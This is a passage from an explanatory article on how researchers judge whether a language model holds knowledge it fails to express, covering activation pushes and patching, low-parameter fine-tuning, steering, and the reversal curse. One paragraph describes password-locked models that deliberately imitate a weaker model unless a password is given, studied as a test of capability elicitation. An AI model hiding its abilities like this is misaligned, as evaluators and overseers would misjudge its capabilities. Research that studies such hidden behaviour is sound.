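| Direct conversion of the activations into logits (the "logit lens") | 23–42% |
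| The same conversion with a learned correction for each layer | 33–43% |
| A probe trained to pick out the right token | 27–31% |
| Control: the same kind of probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |
| Readable by all three readers | 10–16% |

A random choice among nine candidates would be right 11 percent of the time, close to the control. So the readers detected something in a substantial minority of failures, although they often disagreed about which ones.

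However, the test requires only partial knowledge. A model that knows a person was Austrian, but not where in Austria they were born, would still rank "Vienna" above the birthplaces of eight other people. The candidates also don't have to include the wrong answer the model gave.

Ruscio and Thompson then edited the model's final vector, just before its conversion to logits. Every token has its own output vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final vector (multiply matching entries and add up the results). The *projection* of the final vector onto the right answer's output direction therefore measures how much support the answer gets. They set this projection to its median value among the questions that the model had answered correctly. They compared this with several other edits:

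| Edit to the final vector | Failures in which the right first token took the lead |
|---|---|
| Move it the same distance in a random direction | 0–0.6% |
| Remove a direction associated with common words | 1.7–5.4% |
| Set the rival's projection to a level typical of rivals in successful runs | 2.6–7.6% |
| Set the right answer's projection to a level typical of successful runs | 83–92% |
| Set both projections | 86–97% |

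The random edit is an easy control to beat, so the gap between 0.6 and 83 percent is less impressive than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an edit in a random direction will hardly change the logit of any particular token. The comparison rules out only the implausible possibility that any edit of that size would correct the errors.

The edit to the rival is more relevant to the diagnosis because a researcher can apply it knowing only that the model's answer was wrong. It rescued less than 8 percent of failures in every model, and at most 10 percent with a lower target for the rival's projection.

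The right answer may rarely have had much support of its own, or the rival may still have been ahead in many cases, because the edit only brings the rival down to a typical level. The edit also acts at the end of the network and on a single token. If an earlier mechanism promotes several wrong cities at once, lowering one leaves the others in place.

### Why the push cannot show prior knowledge

The push sets support for the right answer to a fixed level, regardless of how much there was before, so a model that had some support ends up with the same amount as a model that had none.

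For example, suppose the right answer's output vector is (1, 0), the rival's is (0.6, 0.8), and the model's final vector is (2, 5). The right answer's logit is 2 and the rival's is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2, so the model gives the wrong answer.

If we raise the projection onto the answer's direction from 2 to 6, the final vector becomes (6, 5) and the right answer's logit rises to 6. But the two output vectors point partly in the same direction, so the rival's logit also rises, to 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.6, and the rival still leads by 1.6. If we raise the projection to 12, the right answer's logit is 12 and the rival's is 11.2, so the right answer leads by 0.8.

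Ruscio and Thompson calculate the rival's remaining lead, or *excess*, before applying the edit. When the output vectors have length 1, as they do here, it is

excess = rival's old logit + overlap × (target − old projection) − target

The overlap is the dot product of the two output vectors, which is 0.6 here. For a target T, the excess is therefore 5.2 + 0.6(T − 2) − T, which simplifies to 4 − 0.4T. The push will fail if the excess is positive, which is the case for any target below 10.

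Now compare this model with two others:

| Model | Final vector | Right answer's logit | Rival's logit | After setting the projection to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some support for the answer | (2, 5) | 2 | 5.2 | Right answer leads, 12 to 11.2 |
| No support for the answer | (0, 5) | 0 | 4 | Right answer leads, 12 to 11.2 |
| More support, stronger rival | (5, 6.5) | 5 | 8.2 | Rival leads, 12.4 to 12 |

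The model with no support for the right answer and the model with some both end up with the final vector (12, 5), so you can't tell from the outcome which one had the relevant knowledge. The push rescues every model except the one with the most support for the right answer.

The excess predicted the real results almost perfectly. It was positive for 7 to 16 percent of failures, and the push rescued none of them. Among the other failures, the push failed to rescue at most four per model, because of a tie or because a third token scored highest. Ruscio and Thompson point out that this accuracy follows from the arithmetic of the edit and isn't independent evidence about what caused the errors.

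The excess explains why rescue rates are a poor guide to what a model knows, even when the researcher supplies the answer. In five models from the newer Qwen3 family, the push rescued 47 percent of failures in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and 85 percent in the largest (14 billion), while the share of failures with a positive excess fell from 51 to 14 percent. The push supplied the answer in both models, but it left the rival ahead more often in the smaller one.

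One missing control is to push the model towards a *wrong* answer, such as another person's birthplace, by setting that answer's projection to the same level. The arithmetic suggests that the model would then give the wrong answer about as often as it gave the right one, which would mean that the rescue rate reflects the strength of the push and not the model's knowledge.

Because the target came from the model's own successes, the experiment does establish that an ordinary amount of support would have been enough in most cases. Ruscio and Thompson interpret the result as showing that support at the output is sufficient, but caution that it doesn't identify the main cause of the errors.

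### Readable answers and complete answers

The push rescued 74 to 90 percent of failures where the right answer was already readable, depending on the reader and the model, compared with 83 to 92 percent of all failures. If it were uncovering answers that the model had nearly given, it should have worked best on the readable failures. Ruscio and Thompson also paired each failure that was readable with the logit lens with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. The readable failures had lower rescue rates in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five.

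The last row of the worked example shows how this could happen. It has the same margin as the first row, −3.2, but both logits are higher. When two failures have the same margin, the one with more support for the right answer must have a stronger rival, and a fixed target is less likely to overcome that rival. The Qwen3 results fit this pattern, since readable failures had more support for the right answer and more often had a positive excess. Ruscio and Thompson don't consider this explanation established for the original eight models.

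With the push applied during text generation, the first token was right in 83 to 92 percent of failures, but the full answer was right in only 30.5 to 38 percent. Some of the other answers may have gone wrong because different names can begin with the same token, so after "John" a model may continue with the wrong surname.

The 30 to 38 percent may include answers that the model didn't know. Some answers consist of a single token, which the push supplied, and the first token of a longer answer can be a strong hint. To estimate knowledge, researchers would have to look only at longer answers and measure how often the model could guess the rest from the first token alone.

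Part of the improvement could also have come from preventing the model from starting its answer with punctuation or another token without letters or digits. In the Qwen3 models, this restriction alone produced 1.5 to 5 percent correct answers, compared with 21 to 37 percent when combined with the push. So the push accounts for most of the improvement, but this result doesn't show where the knowledge came from.

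### Copying activations from a successful wording

Activations from a wording that the model answered correctly are better evidence because the model computed them without help. Ruscio and Thompson tried four prompt formats, which differed only in the labels around the question and the instruction before it. For each of the eight models, they found 18 to 45 questions that the model answered correctly in one format but not in another.

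They took the vector at the last token of the successful run, three quarters of the way through the layers, and copied it to the same place in the failing run. The remaining layers then ran as usual. In other tests, they copied only the outputs of the attention or feed-forward parts in the last quarter of the layers.

| What they copied | Rescued, donor run on the same question | Rescued, donor run on a different question |
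|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the last quarter of layers | 56–89% | 0–12% |
| Feed-forward outputs in the last quarter | 50–90% | 0–10% |
| Attention outputs in the last quarter | 24–64% | 0–36% |

The copied vector completely replaces the failing run's own vector at the last token. It carries everything the donor run has worked out there by that point, possibly including the finished answer. The failing run contributes only the processing in the last layers and whatever attention still brings in from earlier tokens. The high rescue rate shows that these layers can deliver the right answer under the failing format, so the format doesn't force them to suppress it. But the failing run may not have computed that answer itself.

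The comparison with a different question rules out a general effect of copying activations. But it is a weak test of what the copied vector contains, because a donor run on another question would normally bring in that question's answer. A donor run on a different question with the *same* answer, such as one about another person born in Vienna, would be more informative. If that worked equally well, the copied vector would mainly be supplying the word "Vienna", much like a push along that word's output direction.

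Either way, the model answered each of these questions correctly in one of the formats. This is reasonable evidence that it had the fact, although trying several formats also produces some correct answers by chance.

It is harder to tell whether pathways competed in the failing run, because copying both adds the donor's support for the right answer and removes the failing run's support for the wrong one. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing how much each component adds to the right answer's logit in the two runs. If the supporting components add about as much in the failing run, a competing pathway must have outweighed them. If they add almost nothing, the failing prompt probably didn't trigger retrieval.

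Copying at earlier layers leaves more of the computation to the failing run. When Ruscio and Thompson copied component outputs from a group of early layers, they still rescued 21 to 45 percent of the failing prompts. This suggests that some runs diverge well before the answer is complete, but Ruscio and Thompson report no comparison with a different question for those layers.

### Fine-tuning with very little information

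Researchers can limit what fine-tuning supplies by training few parameters or using few examples, then test the model on new questions.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Training could change only 13 numbers, which controlled a fixed set of small adjustments throughout the network. Accuracy on problems outside the training set rose from 76 to 91 percent. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, about enough to list 31 two-digit answers, so it is hard to see how they could contain a method for solving word problems.

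This result came from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Each attempt provides at most one bit of useful information (right or wrong), and training has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Training the same 13 numbers on written solutions instead brought the model to only 83 percent. Morris and colleagues suspect that written solutions contain many irrelevant details, which training also pushes the model to learn.

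It is less clear what the training brought out. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. In a second experiment, with a different prompt format and harder training problems, the same model scored 88 percent on GSM8K before training and 92 percent after training 13 parameters. Much of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore have come from adapting to the test format.

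The results also depend on the model, since Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training, so the update may partly have brought out familiarity with the test.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern with randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

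To interpret such results, we need to know what the same training does to a model without the capability. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the shortest program they could find that brought a model to a given score. The program's length includes any examples, prompts or parameters it contains, but not the model. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B on GSM8K to 72 percent. Without adaptation, none of the three models they tested scored above 30 percent.

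After adaptation, a version of the smaller Olmo3-7B with random parameters scored at most 1.1 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for the pretrained version. The adaptation methods evidently couldn't create the skill by themselves. But a random network can't read English either, so this control doesn't show that pretraining specifically provided mathematical ability. A better comparison would be a model that reads well but has never learned the skill.

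### Measuring what a model has to learn

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching it. They measure a model's loss in bits. If the model gives the right label a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gives it one quarter, the loss is 2 bits. The excess description length (EDL) adds up the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, then subtracts what the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

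EDL = (total loss on first seeing each example) − (number of examples × final loss per new example)

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per example and end with 0.5. The first model's loss stays at 2 for four examples and then falls to 0.5, so its EDL is 4 × 1.5 = 6 bits. The second model's loss stays at 2 for 400 examples before falling to 0.5, so its EDL is 600 bits. The second model had to absorb a hundred times as much information to make the same improvement.

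Donoway and colleagues report that EDL per example falls steadily with more data when a model already has the capability, but rises at first when training has to teach it. Training on randomly shuffled labels gives an EDL close to zero, since there is nothing general to learn. In one of their comparisons, of a kind that a random network can't provide, first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication, reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks, and finds that a single example is sometimes enough to bring out an existing capability.

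Models also learn answer formats quickly, so a model may improve rapidly because it has learned to write "The answer is 12" instead of a paragraph. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself when studying a capability.

The number of bits also has to be small compared with the number needed to specify the capability. A few hundred bits are far too few to specify how to solve unfamiliar word problems. But 17 bits are enough to specify a one-token birthplace, so a tiny update that makes a model name the right city could have taught it the fact. Vergara-Browne and colleagues express this comparison as the length of the shortest program that solves the task without the model, minus the length of the shortest one that solves it with the model. In practice, they can't estimate the first length well and can only find an upper limit for the second.

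For individual facts, it is safer to train on some facts and test on others. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) did this with the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that gives each biological term a code number. The paper trained Llama-3.1-8B Instruct on 400 terms and their codes, and held back another 400 for testing. A code can't normally be worked out from the codes of other terms, so training on the first set shouldn't supply the answers to the second. If the model starts to give correct codes for the held-back terms, it probably knew them already.

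### When an intervention fails despite the capability

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a capability is absent because an intervention didn't bring it out. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) describes a case where one intervention mostly worked and another at the same place didn't. The model was a transformer with 25.7 million parameters, trained on questions about invented worlds. Each prompt described observations of two variables and asked what would happen to one if somebody set the other to a particular value. In some worlds the correlation between the variables was misleading, and the model answered according to it even though a probe could read the true causal structure from the activations.

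Xun first took matched runs that showed the desired behaviour and copied their middle-layer activations into the failing runs, only at the tokens that described the observations. At the best site, this restored an average of 89 percent of the change in behaviour caused by blanking out the observations. That figure measures a change in behaviour, not the share of right answers. Only 48 of 608 worlds met the conditions for this test.

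Xun then steered the model at the same site, using a vector calculated for each prompt. The vector was the difference between the model's average activations with the observations blanked out and with them present, so it didn't depend on the right answer. To measure the result, Xun fitted a straight line relating the causal effects implied by the model's answers to the true effects in 50 other worlds. A perfect model's line would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, while a high intercept indicates a constant pull towards the misleading correlation.

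| Strength of steering | Intercept (ideal 0) | Slope (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.382 | 0.82 |
| Half | 0.311 | 0.68 |
| Full | 0.264 | 0.57 |

Before running the experiment, Xun registered an intercept of 0.08 or less as the threshold for success. Full steering covered only 39 percent of the distance to that threshold. It also moved the slope further from 1, so it may have shrunk the model's responses overall rather than correcting them. Without steering, the model got the direction of the effect wrong in 25 of the 27 worlds where the true effect was negative. With full steering, it still got the direction wrong in 21.

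The copied activations show that this site can control the behaviour. A researcher who had tried only the steering vector might have concluded that the model had no useful causal information there. But the copied activations don't prove that the failing run contained the right answer, because they came from a run that already behaved correctly. They may have worked better than the steering vector partly because they supplied more information.

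Xun concludes that no linear steering vector at this site would be enough, but the data don't support so broad a claim. The experiment tried one fixed vector and one method of calculating a vector for each prompt, at no more than full strength, in one small model. A different vector might have worked better.

Some interventions fail because they are never applied. In another version of the experiment, a detector decided when to apply the steering. It looked reliable during calibration, but later it didn't activate once in 2,400 runs that needed steering. Xun first recorded this as steering that changed the behaviour without improving it, and discovered the mistake only by checking individual runs.

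An earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's study reported that pushing towards the right answer almost never worked in Qwen2.5-3B. However, their code had applied the model's final rescaling step twice, so the logits it calculated agreed with the model's actual first choice only 16 percent of the time. In the corrected study, the push rescued 91 percent of failures in that model, although changes to the prompts may account for some of the difference.

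Pushing a model towards an answer is therefore a useful way to check that the experimental setup works, even though it can't show what the model knows. If a strong push hardly ever produces the answer, the researcher should look for a bug before drawing any conclusion about the model.

A stricter check uses models known to have the capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced models fine-tuned to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used similar models to compare ways to bring out a hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt and starting the model's answer for it had some success, but steering was ineffective.

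Abilities that researchers have hidden on purpose may be harder to reach with steering than those that a competing mechanism overrides in an ordinary model. But these models had the abilities by design, and steering failed to reveal them. A failed steering vector, like a failed probe or ablation, therefore needs to be compared with the result of the same method on a similar capability that the model is known to have.

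## Showing that a capability is absent: facts learned in one direction

A failed intervention makes it less likely that a model has a capability, but often not by much. Suppose a steering method brings out a hidden ability 30 percent of the time if the model has it. A researcher who starts with a 50 percent estimate that the model has the ability should lower it to 41 percent after one failure. Five independent failures would lower it to 14 percent, but five similar steering vectors will often fail for the same reason, so together they may provide little more evidence than one failure.

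A good case for absence therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the quality of the interventions. If researchers know exactly which texts the model learned from, they can tell whether training ever covered what the question requires. They can also check whether the right answer has become any more likely than a wrong one, and whether larger models do better. If they understand how training changes the weights, they can predict the gap instead of just observing it. All of this evidence exists for the reversal curse, at least for facts that researchers taught the models themselves.

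### Facts about invented people

The name comes from *The Reversal Curse* by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned models on statements about fictional people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, so these facts couldn't have been in the models' original training data.

One set of 30 facts always put the name first, and another set of 30 always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. A third set gave its facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements are reversible. Berglund and colleagues then tested the first two sets with ten new prompts per fact. These are the results for the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters:

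| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The scores in the same order show that the model had learned many of the facts. The 50 percent score is probably an underestimate, because a description had to match the reference word for word. In the reverse order, choosing at random among the 30 right names would have scored about 3 percent. The model may have scored even lower because it gave names from the description-first set, which it had practised producing after a description.

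Berglund and colleagues tried to improve accuracy in the reverse direction by varying the training settings, enlarging the dataset, using Llama models as well as GPT-3, and rewriting the facts as questions and answers, but it stayed close to zero. In another experiment, they taught Llama models how to respond to particular questions. The models answered over 80 percent of the test questions correctly when the instruction gave the question before the answer, but less than 7 percent when it gave the answer first ("Answer with X when you see Y").

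The models fail to reverse a fact when they have to retrieve it from their weights. But if the prompt contains "A is B", a model such as GPT-4 can easily work out that B is A.

### Looking for support below the surface

A model with an accuracy of zero could still have a pathway that supports the right name but is outweighed by a rival. In that case, the right name should at least be more likely than some other name from the training data. Berglund and colleagues checked this by comparing the log-probability of the correct name with that of a randomly chosen wrong one after the same description, in three training runs at each of four model sizes.

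The correct and random names both usually had an average log-probability of around −10. A log-probability of −10.5 is about a 1 in 36,000 chance. The difference between the two was not statistically significant in any of the 12 runs, and in 11 of them the correct name was slightly less likely on average.

This comparison could have missed a small effect. The random names came from the fine-tuning data, so they may have included names that the model had learned to produce after other descriptions, which would raise their probability. Judging by the reported differences and p-values, the standard error was at least 0.5 in nearly every run, so a single run could easily have missed a doubling of the right name's probability, which adds only 0.7 to its logarithm. But the test does rule out anything close to normal retrieval. In the direction it was trained on, the model named the right person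 97 percent of the time, which requires a probability thousands of times higher than 1 in 36,000.

In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) taught a Llama model facts with the description first, then asked for the description given the name. A modified training method made the right descriptions more likely than ordinary training did, but it hardly changed the number of exact matches, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the gain. Berglund and colleagues looked for such a gain in likelihood and found none.

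The correct name also had no detectable advantage at any model size, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The larger models therefore showed no sign of having stored the reversed fact more strongly while still giving the wrong answer.

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that rigorously proving a negative is difficult, since models might generalise in a setting they did not find. They also point out that language models learn to predict what people would write, so a model might have inferred the reversed fact and still not state it when asked.

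None of this evidence comes from steering or activation patching. Accuracy and likelihood measurements don't rule out that an intervention could recover a reversed fact, though people often assume that none can. To test this fairly, researchers could compute a general steering vector from facts the model had learned in both directions, then apply it to facts it had learned in only one. They would also need the usual check that the method works on facts the model is known to have.

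### Why training in one direction leaves the other unchanged

Models like GPT-3 learn by predicting each token from the tokens before it. When such a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", it becomes more likely to produce the film after the name. It also becomes a little more likely to begin a sentence with "Daphne". But it never has to predict the name from the film, so training doesn't directly reward a link from the film to the name.

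Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analyzed how learning facts in one direction changes the weights of very simple models. The simplest model is a table that lists, for each ordered pair of tokens, the second token's logit when the first is the input. Training on "A → B" raises the number in row A and column B but doesn't change the number in row B and column A, which is a separate parameter. They proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. Its probability of giving the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never rises above that of a random guess among all tokens in the untrained direction.

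Zhu and colleagues then trained a 24-layer transformer from scratch on 200 pairs of made-up entities, 140 of them in both directions and 60 in only one. For the 60, the model did no better than random guessing in the missing direction. When they gave the model a single entity as input, the logit for its partner was large in every direction the model had trained on and close to zero in the untrained one.

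Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, derive the final weights of a one-layer transformer more explicitly. Their result is easiest to see with two couples. Alice's husband is Bob, and Carol's husband is Dave. The model trains only on questions about the husbands. Each question consists of a person and a relation, and each of these two tokens adds something to the score of every possible answer. Their solution gives the following scores, which I've multiplied by a common factor to get whole numbers:

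| Question | Part of the question | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's husband | "Alice" | −1 | −1 | 7 | −5 |
| | "husband" | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Total | −3 | −3 | **9** | −3 |
| Bob's wife | "Bob" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | "wife" | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| | Total | **2** | **2** | −2 | −2 |

The model gives Bob clearly the highest score when asked about Alice's husband, but it gives Alice and Carol equal scores when asked about Bob's wife. The word "wife" rules out the men, but "Bob" contributes nothing to the scores because the model never had to answer a question about Bob.

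Because every contribution is visible, we can work out what an intervention would do. Doubling the contribution of "Bob" leaves it at zero, and removing the contribution of "wife" leaves all four people tied. So neither amplifying the model's own signal nor removing a competing one can produce the right answer, as we would expect if the capability were absent.

The proof assumes that the model starts with "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband" and attends equally to both parts of the question. Real models have many layers that share parameters between facts, so the zeros needn't be exact. The theory explains why ordinary training leaves a gap, but the experiments are still needed to show that it occurs in larger models.

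### What exactly the models lack

A model could also fail on "Bob's wife" because it hasn't learned how "wife" relates to "husband". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this from the effect of word order. They trained small models from scratch on invented families. For some families, the training text included "A is the father of B" but no statement that B is the son of A. They asked the models who the son of A is. To answer, a model has to convert "father" into "son", but A comes before B, as it did in training.

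Under suitable training conditions, the models answered over 95 percent of such questions correctly, but they did much worse when the question reversed the order of the two people. Zhu, Liu and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the left-to-right order of processing, not a failure to understand inverse relations. The missing capability is therefore quite narrow, since a model can understand the relation and store the fact but still be unable to recall A when given B.

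Transformers can learn to reverse facts they have seen in only one direction. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained standard transformers on artificial facts in which each entity had a single learnable vector instead of a name made of several tokens. The training data gave many facts in both directions, and the models were tested on reversing other facts that had appeared in only one. Their mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, where 1 is a perfect score) was between 0.81 and 0.98, even with only one layer.

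The one-layer proof by Zhu, Huang and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it treats the link from A to B and the link from B to A as separate numbers, while shared entity vectors can tie the two together. Wang and Sun also used far more data, with 2,500 to 100,000 entities for learning the rule, and trained for up to three million steps. They reported each model's best result on the test facts during training, so the scores may be slightly high.

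The same kind of model scored 0.0 percent when the entities had two-token names that shared tokens, as people share first names or surnames. Changing the number of layers didn't help. Wang and Sun suggest that transformers fail to connect an entity in the question with the same entity as a possible answer, and that learning about one name interferes with others that share its tokens. So the architecture can support reversal, but ordinary training on names didn't produce it in these experiments.

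### Training methods that do teach the reverse direction

Ma and colleagues taught reversal without including any reversed facts. They added statements that seem to carry no information, which they call an *identity bridge*. In the one-layer model, these statements map each person to themselves, as in "The name of Alice is Alice".

To see why this could help, consider four weights. The weight *f* links Alice to Alice, *l* links Alice to Bob, *m* links Bob to Bob, and *g* is the missing link from Bob to Alice. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards weights that answer the training questions with the smallest overall size. The relevant measure of size, called the nuclear norm, is in this simplified case

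size = √(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

When the model trains on husband facts alone, l must be at least 1 and the best values of f and m are 0, so the size is 1 + |g|. This is smallest when g is 0, so the model learns no reverse link. Adding the identity statements requires f and m to be at least 1 too. With l, f and m all at 1, the size is √5 (about 2.24) when g is 0 but only 2 when g is 1, so the reverse link now reduces the size. Ma and colleagues prove that in the full one-layer problem, g becomes positive and the model correctly answers the reversed question.

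This didn't carry over directly to a real language model. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 100 invented couples, never learned the reversed facts from plain statements like "The name of Alice is Alice". It did learn some of them when the statements were instead "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Repeating each husband fact six times also helped. With both changes, the model answered about 50 percent of the reversed questions correctly, compared with about zero after training on the husband facts alone.

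Accuracy was close to 100 percent when the "names" were one-token numbers, but only 10 percent for names of three tokens. It also ranged from 12 to 55 percent depending on the strength of weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. The main experiments used the strength that gave the highest accuracy.

A more common remedy is *masked training*, which hides part of a sentence and has the model fill it in. If the hidden part is the name, as in "____ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the model has to predict A from B even though the sentence has the original order. Lv and colleagues tested this with GLM, a model that can train either by filling in blanks or by predicting the next token. They used invented facts with the name first:

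| Model | Training method | Same order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Next token | 69% | 0% |
| GLM-2B | Filling in blanks | 72% | 88% |
| GLM-10B | Next token | 72% | 0% |
| GLM-10B | Filling in blanks | 63% | 74% |

They also adapted the method to Llama models, whose accuracy in the reverse order rose from 0 to about 70 percent.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, then tested which part of masked training matters. They used BERT-style models, which use the words on both sides of a blank, and next-token models given a copy of each sentence with blanks, followed by the complete sentence. The training data included most facts in both directions but the test facts in only one. Models with ordinary next-token training scored close to zero on the test facts.

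| Facts | BERT-style | Next token with a masked copy | Masked training that never hides A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models in the last column still saw A and B together and filled in other blanks, but they never had to predict a hidden A, and they learned nothing about the reverse direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues found the same effect in the forward direction. A BERT-style model trained with B always visible couldn't complete "A is" with B afterwards. A model apparently has to predict a word in a given context during training before it can produce the word there.

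But making A a target isn't always enough. Training Llama on "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help, even though it also requires the model to produce "Alice". The training has to link her name to Bob, or to something the model treats as equivalent to Bob, such as "Alice's husband".

### Whether the two directions share a memory

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether masked training gives the model a single memory of a fact that it can use in both directions. They compared the activations just before the model answers a forward question with those just before it answers the reverse one. Across 20 facts, the two sets were far apart. They also trained a linear probe to recognise the difference between a fact and its reverse. For the next-token model with masked copies, the probe couldn't tell this difference from the one between two unrelated facts. For the BERT-style model, it mostly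 confused a fact's reverse with another fact about the same entity.

They interpret this as evidence that the models store the two directions separately, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Just before answering, a model is preparing to produce B in one case and A in the other, so its activations should differ even if both answers came from a shared memory in earlier layers. And as Coda-Forno and colleagues note, a linear probe can't rule out a more complicated connection between the two.

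Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, which studies models that generate text by filling in blanks in any order. A one-layer model of this kind, trained only on sequences with A before B, answered 34 to 56 percent of the reversed questions correctly, while a comparable next-token model scored 0 percent. According to their analysis, learning to recover A from "____ is B" strengthens a link from B to A, which the model can also use to complete "B is ____".

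A test of different ways to represent word positions supports this explanation. Accuracy in the reverse direction was higher when position affected only where the model directed its attention, and not the information it retrieved from there. The best of these methods exceeded 99 percent accuracy, while methods that mixed position into the information itself reached between 12 and 28 percent.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different links. Jeon and colleagues show that one B-to-A link can serve two word orders, while Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that the B-to-A link is separate from the A-to-B link. In both studies, the model learns the B-to-A link when it is trained to predict A from B.

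### Why a remedy doesn't reveal hidden knowledge

Every remedy changes the weights while the model is learning the facts that appear in the test, so these successes don't show that the models had already learned the reversed facts. The two versions of GLM started from the same parameters and were trained on the same sentences, and only the version that filled in blanks could reverse the facts. This shows that GLM can learn the reversed facts, but not that the next-token version had learned them and failed to output them.

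If ordinary training had stored the reversed facts but something suppressed them, practice at reversing other facts should have lifted the suppression. Coda-Forno and colleagues' next-token models had plenty of such practice. In the dataset of artificial symbols, the training data included 39,800 of the 40,000 possible sequences, leaving out only the reversed versions of 200 facts. The model still scored close to zero on those 200, despite extensive practice with the relations and the question format. This is much easier to explain if training never stored the reversed facts.

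A more direct test would be to teach a model some facts in one direction with ordinary training, then use masked training on a completely different set. If the model could then reverse the first set, masked training would have either made those stored facts accessible in reverse or taught the model a general way to search for them. If it could reverse only the second set, masked training must have taught it those reversed facts one by one.

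Competing mechanisms can still appear after the remedy. During Ma and colleagues' training, Llama quickly learned to repeat the name in the question, answering "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. This shortcut became rare within 200 training steps, then slowly became more common again while the model was learning the correct reversals. Some of the remaining 50 percent of errors may therefore come from competition between the shortcut and a reverse link that the model now has, even if the same errors came from a missing link before training.

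### Finding the answer by testing candidates

A model that can't get from B to A may still be able to answer the question in a roundabout way, because it can get from A to B. Suppose that someone asks who directed "A Journey Through Time". Instead of waiting for a name to come up, the model or the evaluator can go through a list of people and check how likely the film is after each name. By Bayes' rule,

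P(name | film) ∝ P(name) × P(film | name)

where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose there are three equally plausible candidates, and the model gives the film a probability of 0.4 after "Daphne Barrington" but only 0.002 and 0.001 after the other two names. Daphne Barrington then has a 99 percent chance of being the right answer, even if the model gives all three names the same tiny probability when asked directly.

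Candidate testing needs only forward knowledge, which can be imprecise. GPT-3 reproduced the exact description for half of the name-first facts, but candidate testing identifies the right person as long as the description is more likely after that person's name than after the others. It would therefore probably succeed on more than half of these facts, on which GPT-3 scored 0.0 percent when asked directly.

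Testing every candidate is easy with 30 invented people, but impractical for a question about anyone in the world unless something narrows the options. If the evaluator supplies the list of candidates and compares the probabilities, the evaluator has done the search, and the result shows what the model and the procedure can do together. A model that writes out its reasoning could suggest candidates itself, but it would need some other clue, such as a list of directors it knows, to recall the right name.

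A diagnosis of an absent capability has to be specific. When a model has learned a fact only with the name first, the evidence suggests that it has no pathway for retrieving the name from the description when it must answer directly, without a list of candidates. The model may still have the fact, and other methods of answering the question may work.

A probe that scores candidate answers could succeed in the same way, as in the earlier Volvo bus example. If it ranked Daphne Barrington first, the ranking could come from the forward fact rather than from a suppressed answer.

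## Whether large models lack reversed facts or fail to recall them

Experiments on invented people can't settle what happens in a large model trained on many documents about real people. Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. They called this evidence tentative because they didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained.

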